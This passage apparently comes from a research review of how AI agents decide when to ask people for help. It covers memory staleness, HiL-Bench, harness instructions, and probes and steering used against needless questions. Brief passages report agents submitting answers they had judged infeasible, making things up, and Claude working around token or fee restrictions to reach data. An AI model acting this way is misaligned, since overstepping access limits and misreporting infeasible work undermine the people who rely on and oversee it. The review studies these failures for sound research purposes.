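The calculation also combines figures from different sets of episodes. The paper's results by difficulty imply that its success rates cover only the 470 solvable episodes, while the query counts cover all 570. Spreading the successes over all episodes would lower every boundary by about a sixth, but giving credit for recognising impossible tasks would favour asking. The calculation also leaves out the agent's own computation. Full How² used about 38,000 tokens per episode, compared with 39,000 for always asking and 24,000 for memory with rewriting. How² saves almost nothing if the teacher is a cheap model, and is most useful when the teacher is a person or an expensive model.

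### Wrong and outdated answers

A wrong answer stored in memory can spoil every later task that uses it, rather than just one. How² has no way to correct a stored error or delete an old entry. In one failed episode, the rewriting step misread a description of a 3 × 2 pattern, the agent made a carpet instead of a banner, and the faulty recipe stayed in memory.

The experiment had few such errors because its teachers worked from correct plans. Dagan and colleagues first tried language models as teachers for all four kinds of answer. Another model judged only 67% of the general moves and 82% of the exact moves consistent with the planner's solution. Dagan and colleagues therefore used templates for everything except the general descriptions, 95% of which passed. An agent that learns from an ordinary model or a busy colleague would store more mistakes, and they did not test how such mistakes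 affect How².

Plancraft's recipes also never change, whereas prices, policies and preferences do. An agent can adapt the one-step rule to decide when to ask again. Suppose a current answer leads to success with probability 0.9 and an outdated one with probability 0.1. Asking again then gains 0.8 if the stored answer is outdated and nothing if it isn't. At a query cost of 0.04, the agent should ask again once the chance that the answer is outdated exceeds 0.04/0.8, or 5%. If the fact has a 2% chance of changing each day, that happens after three days. The agent should ask somewhat sooner because later tasks will also use the fresh answer.

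The design of the memory matters when someone does supply a new value. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In the hardest tasks, a user stated a fact, revised it in a later episode and then requested something that required the latest value. Without memory, the agents solved none of the tasks that depended on earlier facts. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, success on the revised facts varied by type of memory and by domain:

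| Memory | Success on revised facts |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts of earlier episodes | 0.95–1.00 |
| List of facts in which new values replace old ones | 0.75–1.00 |
| Summary, rewritten after each episode | 0.70–1.00 |
| List of facts plus search | 0.50–0.80 |
| Search for similar passages | 0.35–0.70 |

Search does badly because it returns old and new values together without indicating which is current. Adding search to the list of facts brings the old values back. How² has the same weakness because it stores each new answer under a name and never replaces an earlier one. Full transcripts preserve the order of events but were never the cheapest option. In simple customer support tasks, they added $0.0008 per episode, compared with $0.0002 for the list of facts. Both amounts are tiny compared with the cost of interrupting a person, so the choice should usually depend on reliability.

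In 55 of the episodes with revised facts, the search returned the latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Mishra and Mishra checked their counting method by hand and found that it slightly understates how often agents use what they retrieve. Even so, the failure resembles that of executors that receive good advice and don't follow it.

Replacing old values works only if the system recognises that something has changed, and users often don't announce it. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The message doesn't refer to cycling, but an assistant should no longer plan a bicycle commute. The benchmark tests each of its 400 such cases in three ways. One question asks directly whether the old fact still holds. Another wrongly assumes that it does, for instance by requesting a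 bicycle maintenance plan. The third requests something that depends on the change without mentioning it, such as a commuting plan for the week.

Chao and colleagues tested a range of models and memory systems, including leading models from early 2026, and the best gave acceptable responses to 55.2% of the questions. Systems often found the new information but still acted on the old. Memory makes this form of under-asking more likely, because an agent with an outdated record of how the user travels has no apparent reason to ask, while an agent with no record might.

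One change can also make several entries unreliable. An agent may have stored a supplier's price, a ranking based on it and a decision based on the ranking. If the price changes, the ranking and the decision may be wrong even though nobody has contradicted them. *PACMI* (2026) introduces a test of 100 cases with such chains. The memory also contains a related fact that is still valid and an entry that only looks similar, so a system can't pass by discarding everything that seems connected to the change.

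### Training hints into the weights

A memory has to supply the right text at the right moment, and too much text can lower accuracy. In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama 3.1 70B agent on ToolQA, a set of questions about flights, businesses, research papers and other data. They gave the agent written hints about the available tools and good ways of working. It answered 96.9% of questions correctly when its prompt included only the hints for the current type of task, and 88.4% when the prompt included the hints for all six types, which it would need if it didn't know the type in advance.

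The proposed solution is to train the model to behave as if the hints were in its prompt. First, runs are recorded in which the agent has the relevant hints. A copy of the same model is then trained to assign the same probabilities to each token of those runs without seeing the hints, though each section of the hints still appears 10% of the time during training, partly so that the model doesn't learn to ignore its prompt.

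Further rounds correct the mistakes that remain. A person reads some of the trained agent's failed runs and describes each type of mistake, such as listing the same institution twice. A language model finds the steps where that mistake occurs. The system inserts a corrective hint there ("Remember to remove duplicate institutions"), records what the agent does with the hint, and trains the agent to do the same without it. As in DAgger, the corrections apply to situations the learner itself gets into, but here the person writes one hint for each type of mistake instead of labelling every situation.

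| Agent | Hints in the prompt | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | All | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | All | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Trained agent, round 1 | None | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Trained agent, round 2 | None | 95.7% | 87.3% |
| Trained agent, round 3 | None | 97.9% | 90.3% |

Rounds 2 and 3 took only 36 corrective hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench, a set of office tasks involving email, calendars, spreadsheets and other documents. These counts understate the human effort, because the researchers also wrote the initial hints, read failed runs and described the mistakes. They had correct answers for the training tasks, so they knew which runs had failed. An operator without such answers would have to find the failures first.

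The agent in this experiment never asks for help. The person teaches it between rounds, so nobody has to be available while it works. However, the agent makes each mistake before the person corrects it, which is acceptable in a test but may not be with real customers.

The training carried over to new questions about the same data. When Alakuijala and colleagues held back some of the ToolQA question templates, the trained agent answered 86.4% of questions from those templates correctly, compared with 97.9% on familiar templates. The untrained Llama scored 74.7% with all the hints in its prompt. Training barely changed the model's scores on standard programming and mathematics tests. Alakuijala and colleagues did not test whether an agent trained on ToolQA could then learn OfficeBench without losing its ToolQA skills.

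### Training the skill of asking

Training an agent to ask better questions can also reduce the number it needs. In *Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025), two student models with about 7 billion parameters question a 72-billion-parameter teacher about mathematics and programming problems. The experimenters chose problems that the students usually failed and told the teacher to explain without revealing the final answer. After each turn, they gave the student five attempts and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right.

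Even untrained students' success rose by 0.78 to 0.85 in mathematics and by 0.47 to 0.65 in programming after six turns of conversation. Ambati and colleagues then tried to improve the questions. At each turn, they had either the student or a stronger model write several candidates, and the teacher answered them all. They identified the most helpful question by comparing the student's success after each reply, then trained the student to be more likely to ask questions like the best ones. The trained students matched the untrained students' final results three turns sooner. Questions written by the student itself worked nearly as well as those from the stronger model.

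With this training, the teacher's answers remain only in the conversation, so a student that meets a similar problem the next day has to ask again, although it may ask a better question. Saving the teacher's explanations could also preserve advice that makes the student worse. In the experiments, a 14-billion-parameter teacher lowered the student's programming results, even though the experimenters had chosen problems that this teacher could solve.

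*Socratic Students* finds good questions by trial and error. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) instead trained a small model to imitate a program that calculates which question to ask. The program keeps a probability for each possible state of affairs and updates them all by Bayes' rule after every reply. It then chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty.

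For example, suppose a secret word is one of eight equally likely words. A yes-or-no question that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, and three questions that each halve the remaining words identify the secret one. A question whose answer is yes for only one of the eight words yields about 0.54 bits on average. Unlike the value of help, information gain doesn't depend on whether the information would change the agent's decision, so it suits tasks in which all the hidden information matters.

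The model, Llama 3.1 8B, learned three tasks from simulated conversations between the program and someone who always answered correctly:

| Task | Untrained model | Trained model | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out three hidden logic circuits in 18 queries | 0% solved | 92.7% solved | 100% solved |
| Find the user's favourite among 40 films after 10 comparisons | 3.2% correct | 34.5% correct | 41.0% correct |
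| Guess a secret word from a list of 40 | 32.0 attempts | 3.4 attempts | 2.3 attempts |

For two of the tasks, the model also had to learn to write down what it had worked out so far, such as which words were still possible. A model trained only on the program's guesses needed 19.2 attempts to find the word, while one that kept this record needed 3.4. The first model's guesses usually gave it enough information to identify the word, but it lost track of what they had ruled out. Keeping a record made almost no difference in the circuit task, where the replies are part of the answer.

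Like a memory, the record can preserve a mistake. In seven of 400 games, the model wrongly crossed the secret word off its list and then repeated one guess until its attempts ran out. The program's conversations never contained a faulty list, so they gave the model no example of how to repair one.

The skill did not transfer to new tasks when Li and colleagues trained models on two of the tasks and tested them on the third. On the circuits, the model still solved nothing, and its questions yielded enough information to identify the circuits in 5% of episodes, compared with 46% for the untrained model. The model took 30.0 attempts at the word game instead of 30.6, and it chose the right film 2.8% of the time instead of 2.2%. A separate method, which trained models to rank questions by information gain, also did not transfer in any of the three cases.

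The models had evidently learned procedures for particular tasks. Training on only two tasks did little to make a model learn the principle they share, so training on a wider range might work better. For example, training on HiL-Bench produced help-seeking that carried over between its types of task.

### Memory or weights?

A memory takes little work to set up, but the agent has to search, check and read it in every task. Training takes more work at the start and reduces the work in each task. The three training rounds in *Memento No More* took about 20 hours on four specialised processors for ToolQA and about 32 hours for OfficeBench. Afterwards, the agent read about 5,600 input tokens per ToolQA task, compared with 75,000 for the untrained Llama with all the hints. The saving on OfficeBench was smaller, from 73,000 to 10,000. If a million input tokens cost $1, the shorter ToolQA prompt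 would save about $0.07 per task, so training that cost $700 would pay for itself after roughly 10,000 tasks.

Memory is much easier to correct than model weights. An operator can read an entry, see which tasks used it and change it at once. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) warns that a system that keeps too much may hold outdated or private information, while one that deletes too soon loses context it needs. It therefore recommends that operators be able to review and undo decisions to keep or delete information. Weights contain no separate entry to edit, so correcting the agent in *Memento No More* required new hints and another round of training, which took between 1 and 4 hours of computing. Retraining is practical for fixing a recurring mistake but not for keeping up with a price that changes every week.

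Another model can also use a memory, because it consists of text. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, studied agents that learn from past runs when to refuse a question or ask for clarification. Memories often transferred better to a different model than to a different set of questions. Lessons written as procedures were among the most reliable, which fits How²'s finding that general instructions work better than exact ones when reused.

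Those lessons also made the agents more cautious in general. Averaged over four kinds of memory and two sets of questions, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of acceptable responses to unanswerable questions rose by 11 percentage points, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell by 2 points. For Qwen3-235B, the gain was only 3 points and the loss was similar. Tan and colleagues' combined score gave more weight to accuracy than to caution, and on that score the memories helped DeepSeek-V3.2 slightly and harmed Qwen3-235B.

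Weights trained for one model generally can't be moved to a different one, but the hints used to train them can be reused. An operator can therefore start with a written hint, see whether it helps, and train the model on it only if the hint proves stable and many tasks need it. Facts that change or concern a single user are better kept in a memory where someone can correct them.

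## Do agents ask when they lack information that only a person has?

An agent's memory holds only what someone has already supplied. When a task depends on a fact that only a person knows, the agent has to notice that it lacks the fact and ask instead of guessing.

Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, published *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in April 2026 to measure how well agents ask for information they lack. Each of its 300 tasks lacks several facts that only a simulated human can supply.

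### Building tasks with gaps

Half the tasks are changes to real software projects, and the other half are questions that require a database query. Human annotators removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task, creating 1,131 gaps in all. In 42% of the gaps, a fact is missing, as in a question about the number of "quick pit stops" when nothing defines "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for countries in the Middle East, which users define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

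Annotators could leave out a detail only if the agent could neither find nor guess it. They couldn't leave out a standard port number, for example, because an experienced programmer would try 8080 and probably be right. No missing detail could reveal another, so each needed its own question.

Many gaps become visible only after the agent starts working. A request for "overcrowded" schools seems clear until the agent opens the database and finds nothing that measures crowding. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and access to the human, but not the database or its documentation. It resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore them. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most of what it needs.

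The simulated human is a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a list of each missing piece of information and several ways to ask for it. If the agent's question targets one of these pieces, the model returns the exact answer from the list. Otherwise it replies only "irrelevant question". A broad request for more detail gets that reply, and a question about two missing pieces gets an answer about only one. Human annotators found that 97% of the questions the model accepted were relevant, and that it accepted 91% of the relevant questions.

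Each task also had to pass two checks. Reference models could succeed no more than 5% of the time without the human, which removes tasks that a lucky guess can solve. At least one model had to succeed close to 90% of the time when given every answer, which removes tasks that are too hard for other reasons.

### Scoring the questions

If the researchers counted only the gaps that an agent resolved, an agent could score well by asking about everything. They therefore use two figures. Question precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

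Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of a task's five gaps. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88 = 14.5%, whereas their ordinary average would be 44%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%. The harmonic mean stays near the lower figure, so it also penalises an agent that asks too few questions. An agent that asks only one question and resolves one gap with it has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33%.

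### How much the models lost

The researchers first tested four leading models of early 2026. In the table, a model solves a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds:

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
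| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The best scores here, 39.3% and 9.4%, differ slightly from the 38% and 12% in the paper's text. The losses are large either way. GPT-5.4 went from solving about 101 of the 150 software tasks to solving two.

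The number of gaps per task explains much of this, because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If it resolves each of four gaps independently with a probability of 0.61, it resolves all four in 14% of attempts (0.61⁴) and has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to what Opus achieved on the database tasks.

The researchers think software tasks were harder because models know ordinary programming practice so well that they fill a gap with the usual choice, whereas they can more easily recognise that a company's own definition of a term is missing. This explanation fits Claude and Gemini, which found a much smaller share of the gaps in software tasks. It doesn't fit the two GPT models, which found a slightly larger share there but still solved fewer tasks.

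### Different ways to fail

The researchers also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models asked the fewest questions, between 1 and 1.8 per task, and tended to proceed from wrong beliefs. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called economic_resilience to represent stable economic conditions, even though the documentation said the column did not exist in the database.

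Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but many were too broad to get an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 and identified more of the missing information. It typically failed by continuing to explore without running the query it needed.

Claude also sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Scale's summary of *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) puts this at 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", which are runs where a model pursues the wrong goal or makes something up. The paper's detailed counts make the finding look less striking. The 45% is 9 of 20 database runs in which Claude had nobody to ask. With the human available, the count was 8 of 20 (40%), and the other three models submitted against their own evidence in 29–35% of such failures. Claude differed from them in stating outright in its reasoning that a task was infeasible,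 which a user or monitor could in principle notice.

### Newer models

Scores have since risen a lot. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard of *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. These figures appear to combine both kinds of task and count success within three attempts, as in the paper.

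Better models account for only part of the rise. Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38.3% on the leaderboard, compared with 24% in the paper, so something in the testing has probably changed. But Fable 5.2 solves twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard. The leading models now score in the 75–89% range that the models tested in the spring reached when given every fact.

Newer models have not always scored higher. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, below the older GPT-5.5 at 39.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3%, below Opus 4.7 at 41.7%. Each score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the declines may be due to chance.

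The pass rate also doesn't measure how well an agent asks questions. In the paper's full results, GLM-5.1 solved 21% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20%, but their Ask-F1 scores were 30% and 43%.

### Training a model to ask

Training can reduce under-asking. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested on 30 further tasks of each kind.

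The model earned a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of the task's gaps that it had found. It earned nothing for solving the task. If a task had four gaps and the model found three of them with three questions but also asked two useless ones, its total reward would be 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45.

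With these numbers, the penalty for bothering the human is small. In a task with four gaps, a useful question gains 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 and a useless one loses 0.1, so asking has a positive expected value whenever the chance of hitting a new gap is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. A penalty this small suits a model that hardly ever asks, but an operator would want a larger one if the human is busy.

Elfeki and colleagues report that after training, Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and the models also solved more tasks. Training on only one of these two kinds of task also improved the model's questions on the other, though by less. The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve by itself.

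A model could also improve on both sets of tasks simply by learning that something is always missing and that specific questions work. Every task has three to five gaps and the same simulated human, who answers specific questions and rejects vague ones. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to include tasks with nothing missing.

*CLEAT* (2026) tests a training method on a mix of vague and complete instructions. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. Other methods that asked about equally often differed substantially in how often they judged correctly, so frequent asking is poor evidence of good judgement.

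### Instructions that discourage questions

How readily a model asks also depends on its harness, the program around it that supplies instructions and tools. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in four coding tools: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5, Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenCode with GLM-5.1. The first three have a built-in function for asking the user, but the agents rarely used it. In some cases, the tool's instructions strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code.

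With the default settings, Codex solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code 3%. Trinh and colleagues then added a second function for asking questions and rewrote the instructions. The agents used the added function much more than the built-in one, and the best versions reached 53% for Codex and 15% for Claude Code.

The two tools responded to different wording. Codex improved most with emphatic instructions that it must ask and would otherwise fail, which raised its average number of questions per attempt from 0.5 to 4.7. The same wording added only 0.9 questions for Claude Code. Claude Code's success instead rose by 22%, apparently in relative terms, after the removal of a clause that let it stay silent whenever it believed the existing code held the answer.

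That last rule is safer on HiL-Bench than elsewhere because the annotators made sure that the existing code never contained the answer. In ordinary projects the code often does contain it, so an agent following the rule would ask about things it could look up.

Other experiments also found that the harness affects how often agents ask. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired five models with four harnesses and found that the rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which studied vague instructions for managing computer systems, Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Its authors suspect that an explicit function for asking the user explains the difference. The results of Trinh and colleagues suggest that such a function isn't enough if the instructions around it discourage its use.

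### When the human is less than ideal

The human in HiL-Bench is always available and right, but real users forget requirements, change them and express them loosely. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks with simulated users who behave somewhat more like real ones. A language model played each user as one of 44 characters, such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline. It phrased the request as that character would and answered up to five questions.

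The agents met 68.9% of a task's requirements with the original instructions and 44.1% with the rephrased ones. They rarely asked questions, sending 609 in 3,330 runs, or about one for every five or six runs. Only 24% of those questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out.

Li and colleagues found that requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not improve its results. On rephrased requests, the share of requirements it met went from 43.4% to 42.1%. When it was given the original instructions for tasks that changed something on a website, the share fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated users answered with wishes that the instructions did not contain. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which follows the original instructions, so an agent can lose points for respecting a new wish.

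Under-asking was also a smaller problem here than on HiL-Bench. Of the cases where rephrasing lowered the score, 17.1% lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent worked on what the user had mentioned but still got something wrong.

Even these simulated users may be easier to deal with than real people. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which 451 people replaced the simulated customers in a customer service benchmark. The people were less polite than the simulated customers and gave less complete information at the start.

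HiL-Bench also doesn't account for how long a person takes to answer. A useless question lowers precision by the same amount whether it takes the person two seconds or an hour, and a useful one carries no penalty. The basic objective gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per database task. If that is an average per attempt, three attempts took 13.5 questions, and the model could have solved almost nothing without them. Each question then contributed about 0.393/13.5, or 0.03, of a solved task. If a solved task is worth $20, each question was worth about 58 cents, and the colleague's time to answer it can easily cost more.

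On the same assumption, GPT-5.4 gained slightly more from each question, 0.034 of a solved task, because it asked only 1.7 per attempt. Opus solved more than twice as many tasks, but GPT-5.4 would have been the better choice at any query cost above about 0.026 of a solved task. Above 0.034, asking is not worthwhile for either model. The estimate leaves out fatigue, which could make later questions more burdensome than early ones.

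### Gaps that don't stop the work

Every gap in HiL-Bench prevents a correct solution, so the agent may run into it. A missing restriction is harder to notice because the work can go ahead without it. Huang and colleagues wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, with the goal, context or restrictions either ambiguous or missing. An unclear goal lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Unclear restrictions lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73.0 points. In many of these runs nobody had told the agent the full rule, so the 73.0-point drop measures the harm from proceeding without asking and is weak evidence of willingness to disobey.

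Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. By this estimate, answers would have helped agents finish incomplete work but would not have prevented most violations. The method can improve only the runs in which the agent asked, and an agent that sees no obstacle has little reason to ask.

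*Coding Agents Are Guessing* found a similar weakness. Agents asked more often as it became less clear which system an instruction referred to, but not when a mistake could do more damage. They also asked less often once the purpose of an instruction became wholly vague. Over four levels of increasing vagueness, Claude Code with the Haiku model asked in 30.2%, 33.9%, 63.1% and then 49.6% of runs. The authors attribute the drop to the agent having nothing concrete to ask about.

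Agents sometimes work around a restriction instead of stopping to ask for access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude did this to reach data that required a token or a fee.

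## Why do agents ask questions they could answer themselves?

An agent can ask a person for information it already has. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) give the example of an agent told to ship the draft addressed to Sam. Its workspace holds exactly one such draft, yet the agent asks which draft the user means. The agent usually does the right thing after the reply, so counting solved tasks doesn't measure how often it interrupts someone unnecessarily. The researchers measured how often small open models do this, looked inside the models for the cause and tried several remedies.

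### The same instruction in two workspaces

Each test gives the agent a one-line instruction and a workspace of three items with their attributes. The agent must reply in one line by naming the item to act on or asking one question. The tests come in pairs with the same instruction, which fits only one item in one workspace and is ambiguous in the other. A program compares the two prompts and halts if anything except the list of items differs, so any change in the agent's behaviour must come from the workspace.

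Four of the five models in the main study (Qwen2.5-3B, gemma-2-2b, OLMo-3-7B and Mistral-Nemo-12B) asked a needless question on 84–90% of the clear requests. The fifth, Phi-4, did so on 36%. Qwen asked on about 93% of the ambiguous requests and 84% of the clear ones, so ambiguity made little difference to whether it asked.

The researchers considered 13 models, each from a different family. Their analysis needed models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted when a request was clear, so they excluded three that always asked, two that almost never asked, and three that couldn't keep to the reply format.

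### Measuring the burden on a supervisor

To measure oversight burden, Zavattari and colleagues simulate a supervisor that watches some of the episodes. It intervenes when the agent asks a needless question or acts on an ambiguous request. The burden is

(W + 2I)/N,

where N is the number of episodes, W the number watched and I the number of interventions. In one test of Phi-4, the supervisor watched 61 of 200 episodes and intervened in 10 of them, which gives (61 + 2 × 10)/200 = 0.405. After one attempt at retraining the model, it watched 48 episodes and intervened in 5, so the burden was (48 + 2 × 5)/200 = 0.29, a reduction of 28%.

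Phi-4's failures across all episodes, watched and unwatched, fell much further, from 28 to 10. The burden fell less because three quarters of it came from watching, and the supervisor reduces its watching slowly. It starts with a 50% chance of watching each episode. After an intervention, it always watches the next episode, and each clean episode it sees lowers the chance of watching by 10 percentage points, to a minimum of 5%.

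The burden measure excludes failures in unwatched episodes. This makes sense for errors that nobody notices, but a needless question interrupts someone whether or not a supervisor is watching. The count of all failures therefore better reflects how much over-asking disrupts people.

### What the models represent before they ask

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Zavattari and colleagues trained two simple classifiers, known as probes, on the activations just before the reply. One detects whether the request is ambiguous, and the other predicts whether the model is about to ask a question.

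In four of the five models, the ambiguity probe gave similar readings whether the model asked needlessly or acted. On Qwen's scale, where a negative number means a clear request, the average was −2.22 when it asked needlessly and −2.65 when it acted, so Qwen represented the request as clear even when it asked.

A probe can detect information that doesn't affect a model's decision, so the researchers also altered the activations to see whether the reply changed. Shifting the activations to represent a clearer request stopped at most one of Qwen's 74 needless questions and none of gemma's 76. Shifting them to represent an ambiguous request in cases where the models had acted produced no questions in 13 attempts with Qwen and one in 12 with gemma, but these samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

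Altering the activations that predict asking had a much larger effect. It turned 72–100% of the needless questions into actions, depending on the model, and Qwen acted on the right item 95% of the time. These rates required shifting the activations well past their average value in episodes where the model acts unprompted. Shifting them only to that average changed 12–20% of the questions in four models and 75% in Phi-4. Similar shifts in random directions at the same layers changed none, but the researchers ran that comparison only with the milder method.

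Phi-4's needless questions coincided with real doubt about whether the request was clear. Its ambiguity reading averaged −12 when it asked needlessly and −41 when it acted. Because −12 is still on the clear side of the scale, Phi-4 seems to have been less sure about the request rather than wrong about it, though the researchers describe this as misreading the request.

In four of the five models, better recognition of clear requests would do little by itself to reduce over-asking. These models already recognise clear requests, but whether they ask doesn't depend on that recognition. The evidence for this is strongest in Qwen and gemma, the two models in which the researchers altered the ambiguity reading in both directions. Better recognition might help the fifth model, Phi-4, although the researchers didn't try it.

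### Trying to stop the questions

In 45–67% of early episodes, three models asked a sensible question, received the answer and then asked again. This happened because the program running the agent had left the agent's question out of the next prompt, not because of the models' weights. Once the researchers put the question back, the repeats stopped completely in both models they retested. Checking what an agent can see takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it before changing anything else.

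The researchers next told Qwen not to ask unnecessary questions. In three tests of 200 episodes each, the supervisor's interventions rose from 67 to 80, from 65 to 66 and from 72 to 82. The instruction relies on Qwen to judge which questions are unnecessary, but Qwen makes little use of that judgement when deciding whether to ask. This could explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why interventions increased. The tests are also weak evidence against prompts in general, because they covered only one wording on one small model. In experiments by Trinh and colleagues, coding agents responded strongly to some rewritten instructions.

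A more selective remedy uses the two probes while the agent is running. The system alters the model's activations once, at the start of the reply, and only when the probes indicate that the request is clear and the model is about to ask. Interventions in the same three tests of Qwen fell to 9, 0 and 2, and the burden fell by 73%, 91% and 87%. These reductions depend on which episodes the simulated supervisor happens to watch, and other random choices gave anything from 45% to 95% in the first test. Total failures, which don't depend on that choice, fell by 74–83%.

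The method also cut the burden by 63% on Gemma. A different alteration, which the researchers derived by comparing instructions to always ask and never ask, cut it by 89% under the same two conditions. When to intervene therefore seems to matter more than the exact change. Both versions require access to a model's activations, which rules out most models that operators reach through a provider's interface.

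Retraining a model avoids having to alter its activations during use. Zavattari and colleagues trained each model on the supervisor's corrections, mixed with the model's own replies from episodes that went well. One version changed only the layers around the point where the decision could be altered, and the other changed all of them. To pass, a retrained model had to at least halve both interventions and burden, lose no more than 10 of about 100 useful questions, and stay within 5 points of its previous score on a general test.

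| Model | Selected layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 runs | Passed 0 of 3; lost 11–14 useful questions |
| gemma-2-2b | Passed 0 of 1; stopped asking altogether | Passed 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Passed 0 of 3; lost 12–15 useful questions | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Passed 0 of 3; lost 51–92 useful questions | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

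Training all layers is the better first choice, since it passed 9 of 10 runs on models other than Qwen. But it failed every run on Qwen, where the model also went back to repeating questions after receiving the answers. The researchers twice wrote down a rule for predicting when training only the selected layers would be enough, but both rules failed on new models, so a developer has to retrain the model and test it to find out.

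### Keeping the useful questions

A test for over-asking must also include ambiguous requests. The retrained gemma acted without asking on all 100 clear requests, as it should, but also on all 100 ambiguous ones. A developer who tested only clear requests would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

Even with the selective method, Qwen went ahead without asking on slightly more of the ambiguous requests. The number rose from 8 to 11, from 6 to 8 and from 5 to 9 in the three tests, out of about 100. The burden formula gives such a guess the same weight as a needless question, even though the question might take a few seconds to answer and the guess might send the wrong draft to a customer.

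Whether the system improved depends on how heavily guesses are weighted against needless questions. In the first test, failures fell by 67 overall while guesses rose by 3, so other failures fell by 70. If nearly all of those were needless questions, the system removed about 23 of them for every guess it added. The corresponding figures for the other two tests are about 36 and 21. The change therefore reduces total harm if a guess does less than about 20 times the harm of a needless question. That may well be true when the agent is choosing a file to open, but probably not when it is choosing one to delete.

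The count of useful questions is also flawed because it includes any question asked about an ambiguous request. A model could start asking worse questions, such as ones that offer an option that doesn't exist, without lowering its score.

### How far the results go

The models are small, with about 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the workspace is simplified. A real agent may have to search thousands of files, and it can be hard to establish that only one fits. The supervisor is a fixed rule that has the right answer to every test, while a real supervisor has to work out the answer.

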